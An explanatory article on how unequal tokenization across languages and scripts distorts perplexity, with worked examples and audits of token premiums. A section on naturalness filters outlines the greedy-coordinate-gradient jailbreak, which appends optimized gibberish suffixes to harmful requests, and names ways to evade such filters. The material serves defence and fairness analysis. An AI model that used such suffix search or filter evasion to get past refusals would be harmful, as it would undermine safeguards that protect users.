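# Comparing perplexity across languages and scripts that are tokenized unequally

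## Perplexity, tokens and filters for natural text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. These probabilities show how predictable an existing text is to the model. Perplexity is the usual way to express this as a single number, which is lower the better the model predicts the text. Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models, but engineers also use it in security to hold back incoming text that looks too improbable to be ordinary language.

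Perplexity is an average over tokens, the pieces of text (anything from a single byte to a whole word or more) that a language model processes as single units. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can produce several times as many tokens for the same content in one language as in another. So perplexities for Burmese and English text are averages over different units of text, even when the same model computed both.

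### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

Write a text as a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_N. By the chain rule of probability, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, use to introduce the subject, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

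The first token has nothing before it, so evaluators put an empty string or a special start marker there (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). One pass through the model gives the probabilities at every position, so scoring a prompt takes little compute compared with generating an answer to it.

Products of many small probabilities shrink until a computer can no longer store them, so in practice everyone works with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token that was certain has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit (with logarithms in base 2) or about 0.693 nats (with natural logarithms). Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the surprisals add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text:

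$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=-\log P(x_1,\dots,x_N)$$

This sum is the total surprisal. Papers also call it sentence-level negative log-likelihood. It grows with every token that was not certain, so a cut-off on total surprisal would flag long texts simply for being long. Perplexity removes that effect by dividing by the number of tokens before undoing the logarithm. With S in nats,

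$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(\frac{S}{N}\right)=P(x_1,\dots,x_N)^{-1/N}$$

Take the four-token text "The river froze overnight", with invented probabilities that keep the arithmetic simple.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| river | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| froze | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| overnight | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The probabilities multiply to 1/1,048,576. The surprisals add up to 20 bits, or 13.86 nats. The average is 5 bits per token, or 3.466 nats, and the perplexity is 2⁵ = exp(3.466) = 32. Bits and nats give the same perplexity as long as the base of the power matches the base of the logarithm.

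A perplexity of 32 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of draws from 32 equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words, red, green and blue. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, every text in the language has a perplexity of exactly 3. If the model instead gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, because red is much more likely than the other words, even though all three are still possible at every step.

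Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. A model trained mostly on newspapers will assign high perplexity to Shakespeare, and a model trained on little Amharic will do the same to ordinary Amharic. Text length has a smaller effect. A document that exceeds the model's input limit has to be split into chunks, and tokens at the start of a later chunk tend to look less predictable than they are because they lose the context before them. Text in a language that takes more tokens reaches that limit sooner.

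Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. Biderman and colleagues explain that changing the tokenizer changes both the number of tokens in a document and the average difficulty of predicting the next one. When one model scores texts in two languages, the vocabulary is the same, but how it is divided between the languages still affects the comparison. That division depends on how computers store letters and how tokenizers learn.

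### Bytes, merges and rare scripts

Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, gives each character a number, its code point. UTF-8, which almost the whole web uses, turns code points into bytes. The current standard, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), assigns each code point one to four bytes, depending on its size. The bytes below are in hexadecimal.

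| Code points | Bytes per character | Typical characters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | basic Latin letters, digits, common punctuation | a = 61 |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | Cyrillic, Arabic, Hebrew, many accented Latin letters | д = D0 B4 |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Thai, most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters | न = E0 A4 A8 |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | many emoji, rarer Chinese characters | 😀 = F0 9F 98 80 |

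In UTF-8, the three characters of 한국어, the Korean word for the language, take nine bytes, while the six letters of the English word "Korean" take six. The first byte of a multibyte character gives the character's length in bytes, and the later bytes come from a range reserved for them. Neighbouring characters therefore share their opening bytes. For example, every letter in the Devanagari block begins with E0 A4 or E0 A5.

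Most current tokenizers start from these bytes and build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists OpenAI's o200k_base and Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer as byte-level variants. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) and *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) both describe the procedure. Training starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, so any text can be encoded. The algorithm then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training corpus, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces that pair with the token throughout the corpus. It repeats this for a fixed number of merges, which the developer chooses. Merges usually do not cross word boundaries.

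Here is a toy corpus of 22 words, ignoring spaces: "the" ten times, "rain" six times, "then" five times, and once the Hindi word नमन (*naman*, a respectful greeting). The Hindi word has three letters and nine bytes:

E0 A4 A8 · E0 A4 AE · E0 A4 A8

When two pairs tie, the pair that comes first in the corpus wins.

| Merge | Pair | Count | Tokens now needed for नमन |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 15 | 9 |
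| 2 | th + e | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | r + a | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | ra + i | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | rai + n | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | the + n | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | E0 + A4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | E0 A4 + A8 | 2 | 4 |

After six merges, every English word in the corpus is a single token, while the Hindi word is still nine separate bytes. The seventh merge creates the token E0 A4, which is only the first two of a letter's three bytes. The eighth makes न a single token. A ninth would join न to the first two bytes of the next letter. Real tokenizers also contain tokens that end partway through a character. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) describes Thai merges that attach common characters to E0 B8, the first two bytes of many Thai characters.

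Suppose the developer had stopped at seven merges. To encode a new word, the tokenizer starts from its bytes and applies the learned merges in the order training found them, regardless of how often anything appears in the new text. Neither "train" nor the Hindi word मत ("opinion") was in the corpus. "Train" becomes two tokens, t and rain. मत has two letters but becomes four tokens, two of which are the fragment E0 A4.

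More English makes this worse. Adding the word "snow" to the corpus four times puts its three merges, with a count of 4 each, ahead of E0 + A4, which has a count of 3. A budget of seven merges would then run out before Hindi got any. The same rule applies to real vocabularies of 50,000 or 200,000 tokens and real corpora of many billions of words. Because it counts pairs over the whole corpus, it favours whichever languages supply the most text. The procedure has no rule specific to Hindi. It roughly minimizes the number of tokens in the training corpus, which is mostly English.

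Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, define a character's encoding floor as the number of tokens it takes when no merge covers it. The floor is one token for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic one and three for a Devanagari one. Merges let frequent scripts use far fewer tokens than this. Chinese needs three bytes per character, yet a tokenizer trained on plenty of Chinese will encode many characters, and many whole words, as single tokens. A script that needs many bytes per character and is rare in the corpus stays near its floor. Tokenization can also differ between languages that share an alphabet. Spanish uses almost the same letters as English, but GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the everyday word *hondo* ("deep") into h and ondo, in an example from Jurafsky and Martin.

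### What a naturalness filter is for

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and some attackers use programs to search for wording that gets around the refusal. The filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) are meant to stop an attack of this kind, which uses an optimizer called greedy coordinate gradient. The optimizer appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, estimates which replacements in the string would make a compliant answer more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Because the search doesn't select for readable text, the resulting suffix is usually gibberish made of word fragments and stray punctuation.

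Language models assign very low probabilities to such strings, for the same reason that they assign a scrambled sentence a much lower probability than the same words in order. A naturalness filter runs each incoming text through a scoring model, which need not be the model that will answer, and flags the text if its probability is too low for ordinary language. In the river example, replacing "overnight" with a random fragment that has a probability of 1 in 8,388,608, or 23 bits, raises the total from 20 bits to 40, the average from 5 to 10, and the perplexity from 32 to 1,024.

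In longer prompts, averaging can mask a short suffix. If 80 ordinary tokens at 5 bits each are followed by a 20-token suffix at 15 bits each, the average over all 100 tokens is 7 bits, a perplexity of 128, which might pass. A windowed filter averages over short stretches instead. A ten-token window wholly within the suffix has an average of 15 bits, a perplexity of 32,768.

Either way, someone has to choose the threshold above which the filter flags a text. *Baseline Defenses* used the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests written in plain English, without suffixes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) questions whether one threshold suits all prompts, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could set off false alarms. The paper predicts that the method will work only against attacks that produce unreadable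 text. The filter is unlikely to stop a fluent, persuasive request for something harmful, because such a request is natural language. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for suffixes that score as probable.

A filter's false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts it flags, and its detection rate is the share of unnatural texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Even a small false positive rate matters because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 carries a machine-made suffix, a filter with a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 1% flags about 100 ordinary prompts for each attack. A perplexity threshold also detects a suffix without removing it, so the simplest response to a flag is to refuse the whole prompt.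 *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) aims to overcome this limitation.

A filter with one threshold may not work for people who write in many languages, because two effects can shift the score of ordinary text away from its English value. When a language takes more tokens, the total surprisal is divided by a larger number, which lowers the average. When the scoring model has seen little of a language, the total itself is larger. Either effect could be larger than the other. Scores that are too high cause the filter to refuse ordinary users, while scores that are too low let gibberish through.

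An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between languages. If a filter flags 45 of 9,000 ordinary English prompts and 55 of 1,000 ordinary Hindi prompts, its overall false positive rate is 1%, but the rate is 0.5% for English and 5.5% for Hindi. A Hindi speaker with an ordinary question is then eleven times as likely to be refused as an English speaker. Only separate false positive and detection rates for each language would show such differences.

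## Measuring how many tokens each language needs

How far tokenization shifts a score depends on how many tokens a language takes for the same content as English. Anyone with a tokenizer and a translated text can count them. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, defined the usual measure. Let s_A be a sentence in language A, s_B its translation into language B, and |t(s)| the number of tokens that tokenizer t produces for s. The premium of A relative to B is then

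$$\frac{|t(s_A)|}{|t(s_B)|}$$

Nearly everyone puts English in the denominator, and the ratio is then called the token premium of language A. A premium of 1 is parity, and at a premium of 3 a text takes three times as many tokens as its English version. An audit has four steps:

1. Take a parallel text, meaning the same content in English and in the language of interest.
2. Run the tokenizer on both versions, without special tokens such as start markers.
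3. Divide the language's token count by the English count.
4. Repeat for every tokenizer of interest, because a premium only describes a language under one particular tokenizer.

Most published premiums come from three parallel texts. Petrov and colleagues used about 2,000 sentences from FLORES-200, which human translators put into 200 languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used NTREX-128, which contains 128 professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared 31 languages on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

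Auditing a tokenizer takes little compute because no language model has to run. An audit can cover a private tokenizer if the owner offers a token-counting service. Serval sent 7,991 requests to Anthropic's service to measure the tokenizer of recent Claude models, and subtracted seven tokens of message overhead from each count. An earlier draft subtracted eight, which made the count for every sentence one token too low.

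### Where an audit can go wrong

If sentence i takes aᵢ tokens in the language and eᵢ in English, there are two ways to get a single premium for a corpus of n sentences. The auditor can divide the totals or average the sentence ratios:

$$P_{\text{totals}}=\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i e_i}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{ratios}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The ratio of total tokens can differ from the average of the per-sentence ratios. Suppose one sentence takes 20 tokens in the language and 10 in English, and another takes 10 in the language and 20 in English. Both totals are 30, so the ratio of totals gives a premium of 1. The sentence ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Swapping the languages also gives an average of 1.25, so by this measure each language would appear to need 25% more tokens than the other.

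Real sentence pairs vary much less than this. Serval and Câmara divide totals, while Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, average the ratios. For Shan, a language of Myanmar, Churchill and Skiena get a premium of 19.09 under the GPT-2 tokenizer, while Petrov and colleagues got 18.76. The two teams also used different sets of FLORES-200 sentences, so the choice of average probably matters little here. Totals are still better for estimating a bill, because long sentences cost more than short ones.

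The premium also varies between translations of the same text. Câmara ran the same tokenizer on two independent Brazilian Portuguese versions of the Declaration and got 1.22 and 1.15. That gap hardly matters for Amharic, with a premium near 7, but it is as large as many differences between European languages. The kind of text can matter more. Under o200k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Câmara puts Yorùbá at 3.14 on the Declaration and cites 2.37 from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), which used Python programming lessons. Petrov and colleagues add that FLORES-200 contains many English-centric names and institutions, which may favour English.

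Text that looks identical on screen can produce different token counts. Câmara reports a premium of 3.56 for Vietnamese under o200k, and Churchill and Skiena report 1.50. The difference may come from how the two texts store accents. In Unicode, the Vietnamese letter ế can be a single code point of three bytes, or a plain e followed by two accent marks, for a total of five bytes. A tokenizer with merges for one version may have none for the other. Serval took the sensible precaution of converting every text to the single-code-point form (NFC) before counting.

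A more serious problem affects tokenizers that do not start from bytes. Many of these use one special token for anything outside their vocabulary, so a long span can become a single unknown token. The token count is then low even though the model receives none of the span's content. Tucano, a Brazilian model in Câmara's audit, replaces up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way, and Câmara gives no premium for those languages. Petrov and colleagues leave out any language in which more than 10% of the characters become unknown. That rule excluded 42% of the languages for FlanT5, a Google model.

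Churchill and Skiena's results seem to include several such collapses. They report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese under the tokenizer of T5, FlanT5's predecessor, and 0.49 for Shan under multilingual BERT, an older Google model. Unknown tokens explain the Chinese figure much better than their suggestion that T5's vocabulary must contain many Chinese characters. Nearly all Chinese characters take three bytes, and their own breakdown of that vocabulary has only ten three-byte characters. Petrov and colleagues also excluded Chinese for FlanT5 under their 10% rule.

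A language's premium can also fall because a tokenizer uses more tokens for English. Câmara reports that Tucano, whose vocabulary comes from Portuguese, has lower premiums than six global tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. Guarani, for example, has a premium of 1.61 under Tucano and at least 2.11 under the others. But Portuguese has a premium of 0.64 under Tucano, so the tokenizer probably uses many tokens for English, which lowers every premium. The ratios alone don't show whether Tucano encodes Guarani text in fewer tokens than the other tokenizers do.

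Raw token counts can reveal differences that a premium relative to English hides. In Serval's audit, the Claude tokenizer has an unremarkable French premium of 1.45, but it uses about 122,000 tokens for the French news corpus, while Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, uses 71,000. The Claude tokenizer also uses 84,000 tokens for the English original, while the other tokenizers use 52,000 to 54,000.

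### How large the premiums are

Petrov and colleagues tested cl100k_base, the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used in 2023. Portuguese was closest to English, with a premium of 1.48, meaning that it needed 1.48 times as many tokens for the same text. The premium was 1.64 for Italian, 2.64 for Bulgarian, 3.04 for Standard Arabic and 15.05 for Shan. One Shan word for "you" consists of a consonant and three marks, each with its own code point, and becomes nine tokens, compared with one for the English word.

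OpenAI's vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 to 100,000 for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. Churchill and Skiena measured all three on 997 FLORES-200 sentences.

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
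| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |

Armenian gained almost nothing from the first doubling but a great deal from the second. Shan still takes eight times as many tokens as English, and Amharic has a premium of 5.91 under GPT-4o. Câmara finds a similar pattern on the Declaration. Amharic fell from 10.0 under the oldest tokenizer tested to 6.8 under o200k, while the South American Indigenous languages Guarani, Quechua and Aymara range from about 1.6 to 2.7 under the global tokenizers.

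Serval's September 2026 audit has the newest figures. OpenAI's GPT-5 family also uses o200k, and the other columns cover the tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Google's Gemma 3, and Mistral's models. The same paper presents a French-oriented tokenizer built by Serval's employer, but the table leaves it out.

| Language | o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Tekken |
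|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The median premium of the 124 translations lies between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Some languages vary much more. Hindi, for example, takes a third more tokens than English under Gemma 3 but four and a half times as many under Qwen3. The choice of scoring model for a naturalness filter therefore also determines each language's premium.

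In most of these comparisons the script changes along with the language, so languages written in two scripts allow a cleaner test of the script's effect. Churchill and Skiena averaged premiums over ten tokenizers and found the largest drop for Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, when its text moved from its own Tifinagh script to Latin letters. Petrov and colleagues report that under cl100k_base, Minangkabau, spoken in Sumatra, has a premium of 3.97 in Arabic script and 1.77 in Latin script. Acehnese, also from Sumatra, has premiums of 3.78 and 1.98. Their figure for Standard Arabic falls only from 3.04 to 2.45 when the text is romanized, probably because few Arabic texts on the web are in Latin letters and the tokenizer has learned few useful merges for them.

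A tokenizer built for a language other than English can still favor English over that language's close relatives. CamemBERT, a French model, uses 1.20 times as many tokens for English as for French, but 1.59 times as many for Catalan, which is much closer to French. GottBERT, a German model, uses 1.35 times as many tokens for English as for German, and 1.38 to 1.59 times as many for the Swiss German dialects. Petrov and colleagues suspect that this is because documents in other languages contain so much English. Multilingual models do better. Under XLM-R, a multilingual model from Facebook, the premium falls to 1.16 for Bulgarian and 1.18 for Arabic, though it remains 4.43 for Shan. All five multilingual tokenizers in the study had a premium above 2.5 for at least one language.

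Dropping the learned vocabulary does not produce parity either. CANINE, a Google model that reads one code point at a time, needs 4.6 times as many units for Shan as for Yue Chinese (Cantonese). For ByT5, which reads UTF-8 bytes, the ratio is 4.5. Each Chinese character carries a lot of meaning, while Shan writes its vowel and tone marks as separate characters. English lies between the two, so Shan's premium over English is smaller, at 1.42 for CANINE and 3.94 for ByT5.

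### Price, context and delay

AI companies usually charge per token and limit how many tokens a model can process at once. At Gemma 3's premium of 2.43, the lowest for Khmer in Serval's audit, a report that needs 100,000 tokens in English needs 243,000 in Khmer translation. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 per million for longer ones. If Gemini 3.1 Pro splits text as Gemma 3 does, which Serval also assumes when simulating costs, the English report costs 20 cents to process and the Khmer one 97 cents. The price ratio is twice the token premium because the Khmer version falls in the higher price band.

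A model with a context window of 128,000 tokens could process the whole English report but only about 53% of the Khmer one. Answers in Khmer would also take longer because a model generates one token at a time. An answer of 500 tokens in English would need about 1,215 tokens in Khmer.

Processing time is harder to predict. The attention mechanism compares tokens with one another, so its work grows with the square of the length, here by a factor of almost 6, but the work in other parts of the model grows more slowly. Petrov and colleagues timed the model RoBERTa on FLORES-200 sentences and found that processing time rose linearly with the number of tokens. Shan needed nearly 19 times as many tokens as English but took just under twice as long. The sentences were short, so fixed overhead probably made up most of the time.

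Long conversations widen the gap, because many applications resend the whole history at every turn. Serval simulated an AI agent that adds 5,000 tokens of English content per turn, or the same content in French, which takes 1.41 times as many tokens. The French history passes the 200,000-token price threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. The cumulative surcharge for French rises from 41% to 112%, then falls to 51% by turn 80.

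Researchers first noticed the disparity because of such costs. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues showed that GPT-4 users paid over 12 times as much for text in Shan, Santali, Odia or Dzongkha as for English. The same year, *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, by Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, measured the disparity in what commercial services charged. According to Serval's summary, it also found that models tend to perform worse in languages whose words break into many tokens.

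Charging by the character would change the disparity but not remove it, because Burmese and Shan need about four times as many characters as Yue Chinese for the same text. A company could also use a separate, fairer tokenizer to count tokens for billing. Petrov and colleagues point out that this would help with the price but not with the delay or the context window.

### Why the counts differ

BPE favours languages with a lot of text in the training corpus, but even a small share removes much of a language's disadvantage. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000-token vocabularies on 48 million bytes of European Parliament proceedings, varying only the split between English and French. The French premium on a separate test text was 1.81 to 1.83 with no French in the corpus and 1.17 with a quarter French. Raising the French share from 25% to 75% cut French token counts by only 2.3% and raised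 English counts by 3.8%. Commercial tokenizers have to cover many languages and programming code with one vocabulary, so the gain for each language may be smaller.

Training share is not the only reason some languages need more tokens than others. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on one of 97 languages. Token counts on FLORES-200 differed widely between languages even when the algorithm, vocabulary size and amount of training text (usually 300 megabytes) were the same.

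They then looked for properties that predict the counts. The overlap between a tokenizer's training text and the test text explained 24% of the variance between languages, the average length of the tokens in use explained 17%, and the proportion of spaces explained 16%. Together the three explained 30%.

Correlations like these do not establish causes, so Arnett and colleagues also trained new tokenizers for seven languages with high token counts, using text parallel to English. Token counts changed by only about 1% on average, which suggests that differences in subject matter or text quality are not a major cause. However, the test was not strong, because the new training texts did not significantly increase the measured overlap.

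Changing how spaces are treated had a larger effect. Merges usually stop at spaces, so each word takes at least one token however common it is, and a language that uses more words for the same content has a higher minimum token count. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, both the average token count and its variance between languages fell at every vocabulary size they tried. Some other rules for splitting text before training cause a different problem in Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala. They treat vowel signs as punctuation and break up a written character before any merge can join its parts.

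Vocabulary size also matters, but increasing it equally for every language does not help much. The variance in token count across languages did not differ significantly between the smallest and largest vocabularies. Some languages need a larger vocabulary than others to reach the same compression. Arnett and colleagues fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size for each language, used it to estimate the vocabulary size that would bring the language to a common target, and trained new tokenizers at those sizes. The variance fell to about 15% of what it was with equal vocabulary sizes.

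Some differences remained after these changes, mainly because languages differ in translation length and bytes per character. For example, the French version of the NTREX-128 news text has 1.18 times as many characters as the English original, and the tokenizers use 1.11 to 1.33 times as many tokens per character for French. The premium is the product of these two ratios, so a tokenizer that used as many tokens per character for French as for English would still have a premium of 1.18 on this text. A tokenizer could reach parity only if its French tokens were longer on average than its English ones.

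### Fairer tokenizers and encodings

Foroutan and colleagues propose a parity-aware version of BPE designed to equalize token counts across languages. Before each merge, the algorithm checks which language has the worst compression on a small parallel text. It then finds the most frequent pair in that language's part of the training data and applies the merge to all languages. The finished tokenizer encodes text the same way as standard BPE.

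The Gini coefficient measures how unequal token counts are across languages. It is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 as the counts become more unequal. Two languages that need 40 and 60 tokens per sentence have a coefficient of 0.1. In a comparison with 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the coefficient was 0.064 for ordinary BPE and 0.007 for parity-aware BPE, which is 89% lower. Overall compression was practically unchanged.

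The starting point was already low, partly because the training data gave small languages more than their natural share. The test sentences also came from the same collection as the parallel text used to choose the merges, so counts on other kinds of text may be less equal. A hybrid that learns half of its merges in the ordinary way had a coefficient of 0.015. A version that needs no parallel text during training, and instead uses a preset compression target for each language, only lowered the coefficient to 0.040.

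Models with these tokenizers seem to work as well as models with ordinary ones. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. Accuracy with the hybrid tokenizer was slightly higher than with ordinary BPE in 14 languages and slightly lower in 6, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Petrov and colleagues also estimate that English text would need only 10% more tokens if GPT-4's tokenizer kept a third of its vocabulary.

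An existing model cannot simply switch to a fairer tokenizer, because it has learned a representation for each token in its current one. Developers can add tokens, but the gains so far have been modest. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, and the French premium fell from 1.56 to 1.43.

Churchill and Skiena added tokens to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, without further training. Each character that had previously taken several tokens got a single new one. Representing the new token by the mean of its old pieces' representations worked best on average. To check whether the model could still interpret the text, they compared its internal state with and without the new tokens. The average similarity across 12 languages was 0.81, where 1 means the same direction; it was 0.98 for traditional Chinese and 0.62 for Amharic. Churchill and Skiena doubt how much these values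 say about performance. They also note that the model would divide its probability between a new token and the old pieces that spell the same character. This would distort a surprisal score unless someone corrected for it.

Changing the encoding under the tokenizer reduces token counts for scripts that have few merges. Kim and Jung keep UTF-8 for characters that take one or two bytes and use UTF-16, another Unicode encoding, for the rest. Most characters that take three bytes in UTF-8 take only two in UTF-16. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the average length of a FLORES-200 sentence in Santali, an Indian language with its own script, fell from 341 tokens to 223. Tibetan counts fell by 15% and English counts by 0.3%. The Gini coefficient of the premiums fell from 0.218 to 0.198.

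The benefit shrinks as the vocabulary grows, because more characters get merges of their own. Kim and Jung found that the Gini coefficient fell by 6% to 14% for vocabularies of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but by only 1.9% at 256,000 with their broadest training mix. Using UTF-16 for every character achieved a lower coefficient, 0.160, partly because it raised the average English sentence from 31 tokens to 41.

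### Why equal counts would not be enough

Even if a tokenizer reached perfect parity, so that an English text and its Shan translation took 100 tokens each, their perplexities could still differ because their total surprisal could differ. As an invented example, a model trained on a great deal of English and very little Shan might give the English text a total surprisal of 300 nats and the Shan text 450, for perplexities of about 20 and 90. A filter with a threshold of 50 would pass the English text and flag its translation.

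A premium of 1 is also only an average over a corpus, so token counts would still vary between individual prompts. A prompt full of English product names would take fewer tokens than one full of local place names, even if both were equally ordinary.

Fairer tokenization may still make perplexity somewhat more even across languages. Foroutan and colleagues found notably higher perplexity in some languages with ordinary BPE, and a more uniform pattern with their parity-aware tokenizers. Kim and Jung scored how well their models predict each language by dividing total surprisal by bytes of text, which leaves the number of tokens out of the calculation. Their encoding had cut the inequality in token premiums by 9.4%, but inequality in the prediction scores barely changed. Across three training runs, the average Gini coefficient of those scores was 0.1822 with the new encoding and 0.1819 with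 ordinary UTF-8.

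## How splitting text into more tokens changes perplexity

A language with a high token premium can have low perplexity even if the model predicts it poorly, because perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, and enough extra tokens can bring that average down. Total surprisal does tend to be high in such languages. If a tokenizer breaks Burmese into fragments, its training corpus probably contained little Burmese, and a model trained on similar text should be bad at predicting the language.

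Take the text "The river froze overnight" again, with its 20 bits over four tokens and its perplexity of 32. Suppose another tokenizer splits "overnight" into "over", with a probability of 1/4, and "night", with a probability of 1/2 once "over" has appeared. The two pieces together still have a probability of 1/8, so the total is still 20 bits. But the average over five tokens is 4 bits, and the perplexity is 16. The model predicts the text exactly as well as before. In general, if the same total surprisal covers N′ tokens instead of N,

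$$\mathrm{PPL}'=\mathrm{PPL}^{\,N/N'}$$

Between languages the total changes as well. Let R be the total surprisal of a text in language A divided by that of its English version, and let T be the token premium. Then

$$\frac{\ln \mathrm{PPL}_A}{\ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{English}}}=\frac{R}{T}$$

Language A gets a lower perplexity than English whenever T, the ratio of its token count to that of the English version, is larger than R, the ratio of their total surprisals. For example, if a text's total surprisal is three times as high in Burmese as in English, the Burmese version still has a lower perplexity if it takes more than three times as many tokens.

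### GPT-2 on four languages

*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, scores GPT-2 on FLORES sentences in four languages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English. The study also reports the model's accuracy on grammar tests, where it has to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair. Guessing would be right half the time. The token counts below are the total surprisal divided by the surprisal per token.

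| Language | Perplexity | Surprisal per token (nats) | Total surprisal per sentence (nats) | Tokens per sentence | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 3.91 | 99.34 | about 25 | 97% |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 3.49 | 277.67 | about 80 | 54% |
| Russian | 9.45 | 2.25 | 248.56 | about 110 | 43% |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 2.50 | 251.00 | about 100 | 50% |

GPT-2's perplexity is lowest in Russian and highest in English. On the grammar tests, however, the model is excellent at English and close to guessing in the other three languages, scoring slightly below chance in Russian.

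The Russian sentences have 2.5 times the total surprisal of the English ones but 4.3 times as many tokens, so their surprisal per token is about 58% (2.5/4.3) of the English value. If the same Russian total covered only 25 tokens, the average surprisal per token would be nearly 10 nats and the perplexity about 18,000.

Chinese has the highest total surprisal of the four languages. Its surprisal ratio of 2.8 is only slightly below its token ratio of 3.1, so its perplexity is much closer to that of English. The totals for Chinese, Russian and Arabic are within 12% of one another, but the highest of their perplexities is 3.5 times the lowest. Most of the variation in perplexity among these three languages therefore comes from the tokenizer.

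The recovered token counts are rough because the published scores are probably averages over sentences, and dividing one average by another only approximates the average token count. Churchill and Skiena give an average of 21 words for a FLORES-200 sentence, which makes 25 English tokens plausible. Petrov and colleagues measured GPT-2 premiums of 3.21 for Chinese and 4.40 for Arabic, compared with 3.1 and 3.9 here. These errors do not affect the conclusion, since the premium for Arabic would have to fall below 2.5 before its perplexity exceeded that of English.

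Individual Russian tokens are easier for GPT-2 to predict than English ones. *Apples to Apples?* also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which scores a token 1 if it was the model's top choice, 1/2 if it was the second choice, and so on. The average was 0.51 for Russian and 0.43 for English. The perplexity of 9.45 correctly measures how well GPT-2 predicts fragments of Russian words, but it should not be taken as a measure of how well GPT-2 models Russian as a language.

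### Why the extra tokens are easy to predict

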